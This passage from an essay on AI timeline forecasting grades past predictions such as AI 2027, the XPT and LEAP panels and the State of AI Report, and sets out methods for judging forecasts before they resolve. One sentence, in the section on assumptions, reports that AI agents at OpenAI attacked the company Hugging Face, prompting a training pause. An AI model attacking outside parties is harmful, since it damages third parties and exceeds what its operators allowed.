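He blames two mistakes. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast or return to the older pace, so he often forecast a pace in between, but it stayed fast. Second, he treated a rise from 10% to 12% on a benchmark as comparable to one from 2% to 4%, when steady progress that doubles a score of 2% is more likely to also double a score of 10%, to 20%. Forecasting a gain of two points a year for a score that is doubling produces large errors within a few years.

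### A famous open problem

The largest apparent miss is in mathematics. Todd reports that the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof, and Todd expects that validation could take several years. In October OpenAI claimed hundreds more results on open problems. Many have proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warns that the rest could contain errors.

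If the Navier–Stokes proof holds, the median date of 2054 was 28 years too late. The error may be less serious than it sounds, because a median of 2054 still leaves some chance of a proof by 2026. If a forecaster assumed a constant yearly chance, a median 30 years away implies a 2.3% chance each year and about a 4% chance by September 2026. The proof would then be about as surprising as the olympiad gold. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, which would earn a Brier score of 0.86.

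Optimistic forecasters could also score badly. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, so his Brier score is 0.36. The constant-chance forecaster would have given about 2% and scored almost zero. If the question had allowed any AI and closed at the end of 2026, and if the proof is correct, 60% would have scored 0.16 and the constant-chance forecast of 4.5% would have scored 0.91. Either forecaster can score badly when there is only one deadline, which is a good reason to ask for probabilities at several dates.

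### How *AI 2027* has done

*AI 2027* described events from 2025 onwards in enough detail for its authors to grade it. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that the measurable quantities moved at about 65% of the predicted pace during 2025, so a change that takes 12 months in the scenario would take about 18 in reality. The AI Futures Project judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. For example, agents that use a computer on someone's behalf appeared but struggled to find users, as predicted.

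The results varied a lot by subject:

| Quantity | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Highest company valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall grade depends on choices the authors had to make. They averaged within categories first, because seven of their 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Treating all 15 equally would have raised the grade to 75% (mean) or 84% (median). METR's 80% horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace on the project's original graph, but that graph contained an error. The horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a path from the project's own model. A reader who had relied on the published graph might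 reasonably insist on 0.66.

The weakest grade was for how much AI speeds up research, which matters most to the rest of the scenario. One of the graders wrote on the blog Second Thoughts that it was low mainly because the project had revised its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. That revision is weak evidence of how fast the help has grown since.

By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues had raised their estimate of the overall pace to 70–90%. Revenue was well ahead of the scenario, which gave the largest company $38 billion in September 2026, whereas Todd puts Anthropic's revenue at around $65 billion. Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. All the pace grades come from its own authors, who have an interest in its reputation. But they published every prediction in a spreadsheet, and their first grade was unflattering, suggesting that AI would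 take over AI research later than in the scenario.

A pace below 100% isn't exactly a failed forecast either. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. The team wanted a plausible, specific story and knew that reality would differ. A good grade for 2025 and 2026 also doesn't test the scenario's most disputed claim, that automated coding leads to superintelligence within a year. The team guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to say confidently whether this would begin in 2027.

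### Claims that came too early

Public claims by prominent people have a much worse record. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor graded 12 predictions about that year. Nine overestimated AI, and only one, her own, underestimated it. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. Taylor marked this mostly false, but noted that AI's uneven abilities make the comparison difficult.

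She also marked false a claim by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. Anthropic itself came closer to this than the rest of the world. In January 2026 the head of its programming tool said AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Anthropic's later official figure, for code merged in May 2026, was over 80%. Both figures date from after the deadline, so they don't show that the claim came true on time, and they measure AI's share of lines of code rather than its share of programmers' work.

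AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that uses AI models to check its verdicts, likewise counts Musk and Amodei as wrong, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025. The verdict on Altman is debatable, because Anthropic's programming agent had annualized revenue of over $500 million by September 2025. Of the five claims the site had settled by September 2026, only Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet on an olympiad gold by 2025 had come true.

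Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, made the oldest of the site's failed forecasts. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), Hinton gave two reasons for the error: cheaper readings led hospitals to order more scans, and he had based his idea of the job on one former student who only read scans. He had thought about what the machine could do but hardly at all about the occupation, and anyone forecasting the automation of work could easily make the same mistake.

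These lists can't show how often such claims fail. Taylor says that people who expect impressive AI are more likely to make striking short-range predictions, and the Ledger is designed to collect the most attention-grabbing ones. Few of the claims come with a probability, so a reader can't tell whether "we expect" means 55% or 95%.

Todd is kinder to company leaders, suggesting that anyone who assumed their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have done well. But that rule allows up to three times the stated wait, which adds far more time to longer predictions. In 2025 Anthropic said it expected AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* put the chance of this at around 6%. Tripling a wait of about two years would move the date to roughly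 2031, so Anthropic's prediction could count as nearly right until then. Amodei's claim at Davos in January 2026 will be easier to check. He gave AI six to 12 months to handle most software engineering from start to finish, so the longer deadline falls in January 2027.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on national output or employment by now. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, but that the growth and job losses expected by those who predicted a transformed world have not yet happened. He finds the contrast puzzling. Part of the explanation may be that little economic change is a safe forecast over two years, which someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2060 could both have made.

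An older Open Philanthropy analysis of a Metaculus tournament found a similar gap between test scores and other measures. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. AI revenue, however, has since grown faster than almost anyone predicted.

### Does short-range skill carry over to AGI?

The organised forecasts since 2022 are evidence against the idea that forecasters generally expect AI too soon, which makes early dates for AGI harder to dismiss. Even the AI Digest's respondents, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030, underestimated revenue and cybersecurity skills. Wishful thinking may still affect particular people, most obviously company leaders. Forecasters could also underestimate next year's benchmark results and still overestimate progress in the 2030s, if benchmarks turn out to have little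 to do with replacing workers.

So far, the forecasts that have come due don't show whose AGI date to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. Epoch AI reported that in the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. Its explanation is that two people can agree about next year's scores and disagree about what the scores mean. For example, Erdil's dates were later than Lifland's largely because Erdil doubted that benchmarks measure progress towards AGI, so a run of high scores gives him less reason to change his mind.

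Trusting the experts more than the superforecasters because the experts did better on the AI questions doesn't help much either. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* (Hadshar, 2023) reports both groups' forecasts of whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave 1% and the AI experts 9%, though only five AI experts answered. A reader who weighted both groups equally would say 5%. Weighting them in proportion to the chance each had given the olympiad gold would give the experts 79% of the weight and raise the answer to about 7%. Trusting only the experts would raise it to 9%. Anyone who now puts AGI by 2030 at 30% must therefore have based that estimate on evidence from the past four years rather than on a choice between the 2022 groups.

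It is unclear which of the superforecasters' AGI forecasts a good record would support. Their median forecast was a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. In a survey just after the tournament, they gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour or transform the world as much, and participants weren't rewarded for accuracy and didn't discuss their answers in teams. Still, the extra 20 years should have raised their estimate unless they thought the second target was much harder. Hadshar notes that superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics, and that there is little evidence they are as skilled on technical subjects.

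The LEAP panelists have adjusted their forecasts slightly in response to their errors. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 of them to predict AI's effect on society by 2040 on Silver's ten-level scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had underestimated AI more, moved about twice as far. No resolved question has tested how much a benchmark score should change a forecast for 2040, so it is unclear whether either group moved far enough.

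The longest detailed AI forecast to come due is Kokotajlo's 2021 year-by-year account of AI up to 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander judges it almost entirely right, though he co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Among the mistakes Alexander lists, Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but both happened in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. This record is better evidence about AGI dates than a year of benchmark scores, because it covers five years and includes politics. But many others wrote such forecasts, and people remember his because it did well.

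The tournament's next questions come due in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. If he has, the superforecasters' Brier score on that question will be 0.98 and the experts' 0.83. If he hasn't, both scores will be under 0.01, which will show little difference in accuracy between the two groups.

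## How to judge a forecast before its date arrives

People who have to act on a forecast of AGI need to judge it years before anyone can give it a Brier or logarithmic score. They can examine how the forecaster arrived at the date, what would prove her wrong, and how she has changed her mind. These checks can expose a bad forecast but can't show that a date is right.

### A checkable target

If a forecast doesn't name an event that people will recognise, its author and critics can both claim afterwards to have been right. For example, the State of AI Report, an annual review published by the AI investor Nathan Benaich, includes predictions for the following year. *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), from the October 2026 edition, lists nine, and the last reads, in full, "AGI 2027."

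The AGI prediction in the 2026 edition comes with no definition, probability or criterion. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), the essay that launched the edition, presents three of the other predictions but not this one. A year earlier, *2025年人工智能现状报告* (Benaich, 2025), a Chinese site's copy of the previous edition, acknowledged that AGI has no agreed definition and used the word for machines that could match human intelligence, which leaves open which humans, at which tasks and at what cost. The deadline is also unclear, because if the next edition comes out in October too, Benaich's team will have to grade the prediction with almost three months of 2027 left.

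This prediction falls short of the team's own standard. On a page about its record, the State of AI Report (2026) promises that every prediction has "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean blog post, went through all nine predictions and judged this the only one that nobody could grade. Lee also suggests that leaving out a definition of AGI might be more honest, since strict definitions put AGI decades away and loose ones put it in the past, so the choice largely determines the answer. But a forecaster with that worry could give two or three definitions and a date for each.

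Numerical thresholds make even a failed prediction informative. In 2025 Benaich's team predicted that AI agents would account for over 5% of a major retailer's online sales and that advertising spending on agents would reach $5 billion. People did start to shop through agents, but the team found no evidence of either figure and graded the prediction a miss. Lee considers it the most useful of that year's predictions, because it showed that shopping through agents had begun but was still small.

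Thresholds help less when forecasters grade their own predictions. In 2021 the team predicted that an image-recognition model would match the best score of the time, 90.88%, with a tenth of the record-holder's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A year later it counted the prediction as correct, citing a Google model that scored 89.53%. That model had 475 million parameters, about a fifth of the record-holder's 2.44 billion, so it met neither condition. Readers can check this only because the team publishes a reason for every grade.

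When a forecaster leaves the target vague, Armstrong and Sotala recommend extracting the most reasonable claim that observation could refute. They warn against picking whichever version is easiest to defend or to ridicule. Their method can work even on arguments that look purely philosophical. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine couldn't recognise the truth of a certain logical sentence about itself. Armstrong and Sotala extract a weaker claim, that programmers of advanced AI will have to solve problems caused by self-reference. This claim can be checked and is more likely to be true, but it is compatible with many more futures.

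The same list of predictions contains a good test of "AGI 2027". Benaich's team also expects an autonomous AI team that sets its own agenda to beat human-led research on AI models, given equal time and computing power. Under most definitions of AGI, anyone who expects it in 2027 should expect this too. If it doesn't happen, that will count against the larger prediction, but even if it does, people can still argue about whether the AI could do other kinds of work.

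A checkable target may still be the wrong one, as Narayanan and Kapoor complained about questions that define AGI by exam results.

### Probabilities and assumptions

A single year also doesn't show how confident the forecaster is. If AGI doesn't arrive, a forecast of "AGI 2027" gets a Brier score of 0.30 if it meant a 55% chance and 0.90 if it meant 95%. A distribution over several dates states that confidence and gives readers something to check as each date passes. But anyone can write down a distribution, and a very wide one may only show that the forecaster was being cautious.

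When forecasters state their assumptions, readers can find the one they reject. Armstrong and Sotala note that experts often make broad arguments that don't address each other's points, so outsiders choose by taste or by admiration for the person. Once the disagreement is narrowed to one assumption, such as whether more computing power is enough to produce AI, outsiders can ask which expert knows about that subject. The search for assumptions can go too far, because every assumption rests on others. Armstrong and Sotala suggest stopping when most of the people involved agree that they have found the real source of their disagreement.

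They also suggest testing forecasts by people without relevant expertise by asking whether they would be equally convincing if they came from somebody else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or Warren Buffett. A published calculation is nearly as convincing without its author's name, but "AGI 2027" loses almost all its force because it comes with no argument.

Some assumptions make a forecast harder to refute. In November, Lifland and colleagues predicted a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if there was no substantial deliberate slowdown. According to Benaich, OpenAI had already disclosed a pause in some of its training by then, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic had paused selected research. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, people may disagree about whether the forecast was wrong or there had been a substantial deliberate slowdown.

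A forecaster can avoid this by also giving an unconditional probability. Suppose she thinks the milestone has a 60% chance in 2027 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%. Her overall probability is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

Anyone can score that number at the end of 2027 without deciding whether there was a slowdown.

### Changing the inputs and changing history

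If a forecast comes from a model, readers can vary each input and see how far the date moves. The date can't be more certain than the input it depends on most. In the example using Kokotajlo's figures for coding uplift, changing today's uplift from 4x to 1.04x made the forecast date for the automated coder 31 months later, so the forecast's reliability depends on how well anyone knows today's uplift.

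A forecast can be unreliable even if its date barely changes when the inputs are varied. The date produced by the model behind *AI 2027* hardly changed with the starting time horizon, the measurement the forecast was supposed to be based on. Varying the inputs also can't reveal a factor that the model leaves out.

Armstrong and Sotala propose a counterfactual resiliency check for factors outside the model. The reader imagines that history had gone slightly differently in some way the model ignores, and asks whether the model would still have worked. They apply the check to a model by the economist Robin Hanson, who used the dates of past economic revolutions to argue that another is due. If the industrial revolution depended on Protestantism, and Protestantism was an accident that depended on Martin Luther, then the dates in Hanson's model would have been different without Luther. Someone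 who accepts the model therefore has to believe either that Protestantism was bound to appear or that the industrial revolution didn't depend on it.

This check reveals the unstated assumptions in Hanson's model. Armstrong and Sotala don't claim that it refutes him, since his critics could be wrong about Luther. Moore's law did better under the same check because it seemed to depend mainly on a market economy and the absence of a major catastrophe.

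METR's trend line contains only the release dates of AI models and their time horizons. If ChatGPT had flopped in 2022 and investors had lost interest, companies would have bought far fewer chips, and time horizons would probably have grown more slowly. A forecaster who extends the line to 2035 therefore assumes that investment will keep growing fast enough, or that something else will replace it. That assumption is much safer for a forecast to 2028, when companies will be using many data centres that they have already paid for. Nobody can rerun history to find out what would have happened, so imagining such cases mostly helps people see what they disagree about.

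### Interim predictions and earlier records

A forecaster who expects AGI in 2035 should be able to name something that will probably happen by 2028 if she is right. The prediction is most useful if people who expect AGI later also expect the opposite result. Suppose a reader gives a 50% chance to AGI around 2030 and a 50% chance to AGI around 2060. If a milestone has an 80% chance of happening under the early view and a 70% chance under the late view, seeing it happen raises the reader's probability for the early view from 50% to only 53%. If the milestone had a 20% chance under the late view, that probability would rise to 80%.

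Benchmark scores only partly separate the two views. Epoch AI found that people in the AI Digest survey who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores than other respondents. But no score will settle the question for someone like Erdil, who doubts that benchmarks provide much evidence about AGI. Such people need an interim question about work itself, such as whether a large software company has stopped hiring programmers.

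A forecaster's record on related questions helps readers judge a new forecast if they know how hard those questions were. Benaich's team has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, of which 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. That 48% hit rate would be poor for nearly certain events and excellent for events with a 10% chance. The State of AI Report argues that most of its predictions concerned unlikely events, but the team gave no probabilities, so readers can't check how good the record is.

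The team's misses are more informative than its hit rate because, by its own account, they were usually wrong about timing more than direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the US-China trade war within a year, but chips became central to American export controls only by 2022. Because the team tends to predict events too early, it is a weak source for a prediction that AGI will arrive within about a year.

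A good record on geopolitics, such as the superforecasters', may not carry over to AI, as Todd's comparison showed.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

Organisers of forecasting tournaments also can't reward accuracy on a question whose answer will come in 2050, so participants have little reason to think hard about it. Karger and colleagues, in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), proposed rewarding forecasters for predicting one another. Each person estimates the median answer of a separate group of skilled forecasters, and her reward depends on how close she gets. If she doesn't know what they will say, her best guide is often the evidence they will also be looking at. The organisers can pay her as soon as both groups have answered.

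Scoring forecasters on how closely they match other forecasters' answers risks rewarding a shared error as much as a shared insight. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave an AI a 2.3% chance of winning math olympiad gold by 2025. If a forecaster believed the chance was 60% but could guess the superforecasters' answer, and her penalty was the squared distance from it, she would have been penalized 0.33 for reporting 60% and nothing for reporting 2.3%. After an AI won gold, her Brier score, where lower is better, would have been 0.16 for 60% and 0.95 for 2.3%.

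AI forecasters are especially likely to share the same errors because they read the same papers and often know each other's predicted dates. Organisers of group forecasts can reduce this risk by including questions that resolve within a year and scoring the answers once the outcomes are known. This would reveal whether a group is wrong about next year's AI, but not whether it is wrong only about the 2040s.

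### The test of revisions

A forecaster's changes of mind are evidence about her judgement even before the outcome is known. If she expects to give AGI by 2035 a higher probability next month, she already has a reason to raise it today. A rational forecaster may know that news is coming, but her current probability equals the average of the probabilities she might hold after it, weighted by how likely each one is.

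The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, use this to test whether people change their minds too much. They measure movement as the squared change in probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Let p be today's probability and q the next one, and let E stand for the average over everything that might happen. Since the average of q is p,

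E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p² = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)]

The left side is the expected movement and the right side is the expected fall in uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster at 20% thinks next month's news has a 25% chance of raising her to 50% and a 75% chance of lowering her to 10%. Her expected movement is 0.25 × 0.09 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.03. Her uncertainty is 0.16 now and will average 0.13 after the news, so its expected fall is also 0.03.

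Suppose a forecaster gives the same event successive probabilities of 20%, 50%, 20% and 50%. Each change is 0.3, or 0.09 when squared, so her total movement is 0.27. A rational forecaster who starts at 20% has 0.16 of uncertainty to lose, so her movement should average 0.16 over the whole life of the question, including the final jump to 0% or 100%. This forecaster has already moved more than that, while her uncertainty has risen from 0.16 to 0.25.

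One such path proves nothing, because the equality holds only on average and real news can point in opposite directions. A rational forecaster at 20% has at most a 40% chance of ever reaching 50% (0.2/0.5), since a higher chance would have justified starting above 20%. From 50%, she has at most a 62.5% chance of falling back to 20% (0.5/0.8, by the same reasoning about the event not happening). Her chance of then returning to 50% is again at most 40%. Multiplied together, these give

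0.4 × 0.625 × 0.4 = 0.10

A rational person will therefore follow this path at most one time in ten. Among twenty people forecasting unrelated questions, no more than about two should follow it. If ten did, they would almost certainly be overreacting to news. Twenty people forecasting AGI don't provide twenty independent tests, though, because the same new models and METR reports change all their forecasts at once.

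The test needs one event and one fixed deadline, because a forecaster's median date can move even when her view hasn't changed. If she gives AGI a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, her median is always 20 years away. In 2026 she gives AGI by 2046 a 50% chance, and if it hasn't arrived by 2031, she will give it 40%. There is also a 16% chance that AGI arrives by 2031, which would raise her probability to 100%, so the average over both outcomes is still 50%. As long as AGI hasn't arrived, probabilities for a fixed date should therefore fall a little on average, unless other news raises them.

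Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all recently shifted towards earlier dates, and they think this consistency strengthens the signal. The shift may also mean that forecasters adjust too slowly, as the three successive moves in the AI Impacts survey suggest. But all these methods respond to the same few years of fast progress, so they could all be reflecting a single surprise.

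The AI Futures Project's dates look more like the zigzag. They moved from 2027 to a range of 2029 to 2032 in February 2026, according to Observer, and were back at 2027 by November. Nobody can calculate the movement because the dates are for different milestones. If the group published the probability of the same event at every update, such as a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, outsiders could begin to apply the test.

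### Three forecasts compared

The table applies these tests to "AGI 2027", to the LEAP experts' date for AGI, and to the AI Futures forecast of November 2026.

| Test | State of AI Report | LEAP experts | AI Futures, in Lifland and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable target | No definition with the prediction | Detailed definition, and a majority of the panel decides | Defined by what a company would prefer, which outsiders may never learn |
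| Probabilities | None | 80% before 2100 and, if so, 50% by 2050 | "Likely" in 2027 |
| Assumptions | None given | Dates assume arrival before 2100 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Sensitivity to inputs | No inputs to vary | No shared model to vary | Several methods, with dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 |
| Interim predictions | Eight others on the same list, some of them relevant | Regular questions on benchmarks and revenue | Speed of AI progress, month by month |
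| Related record | 33 hits in 69, graded by its authors | Mostly too low on AI | 2025 events came at about 65% of the predicted pace, graded by its authors |
| Revisions | No earlier date for AGI | The same people can answer again | Frequent and explained, but the milestone changes |

"AGI 2027" does worst of the three, though it could turn out closer to the truth than the LEAP date. Even then, readers would have learned little about whose reasoning to trust next time, because they never saw any. LEAP has a clear target and a way to decide the outcome, but the reasons for its date are spread across many experts' heads. Lifland and colleagues explain their reasoning at length, so critics can challenge it, but the event they forecast is hard to observe. Their model's failure in November counts against it, but forecasters who never make a prediction that could fail are harder to trust.

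Lee compared the same three forecasters and warned against setting their dates side by side, because the forecasts are about different things. That was fair for the April forecast that Lee used, which was about an automated coder. But Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, and such AI would probably meet LEAP's definition of AGI if it were on sale and cheap enough. The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The two groups therefore give similar probabilities to similar events more than twenty years apart, and differences in definition can't explain most of that gap. Sarma and colleagues describe similar disagreement within organisations, where people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

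### Planning for a range of dates

Governments can't wait for this disagreement to end. Sarma and colleagues rate the signals forecasters use, giving high ratings to computing power and investment and low ones to specific dates. They note that the ratings don't measure accuracy, which nobody can measure until more forecasts resolve. Investment is also less independent of the forecasts than it looks, because investors read them. A popular early date can attract investment that then seems to confirm it.

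Sarma and colleagues mainly advise preparing for a range of dates instead of arguing about the most likely one. They want governments to treat early AGI the way defence planners treat a war over Taiwan, which they prepare for without first agreeing on its probability. Governments can base safety rules on what AI systems can do, and help for workers on job losses as they appear.

They also recommend choosing in advance which events would force a change of plan. Their examples include AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. The nearest published figure for the second is Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research work in August 2026. That estimate covers only one company, and people supervised the work, so a government using this trigger would first have to decide how to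 measure that automation.

Such plans still need probabilities. Sarma and colleagues tell planners to concentrate on plausible scenarios, and deciding which are plausible takes a rough estimate of probability. They also concede that much of the preparation they describe would have to happen far faster if AGI is one to four years away, so a planner has to judge how likely that is before setting a schedule. Planners also need probabilities to decide how to divide limited money among scenarios.

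Suppose AGI by 2030 would cause a city $50 million in losses that it could prevent by preparing now. If preparing costs $10 million, it is worth doing when the chance of AGI by 2030 is above 20% (10/50). If credible forecasts range from 5% to 50%, the city has to decide which ones to believe. If preparing costs $1 million, the threshold is 2%, and the city should prepare whichever forecast is right. If it costs $40 million, the threshold is 80%, and none of the forecasts would justify preparing.

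If a government is considering a law to slow AI down, a forecast of a 20% chance of AGI by 2030 isn't enough, because it doesn't show how much the law would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend asking forecasters for conditional probabilities, such as the chance of AGI by 2030 with the law and without it. Only one of those two futures will happen, so nobody can score the forecast for the other.
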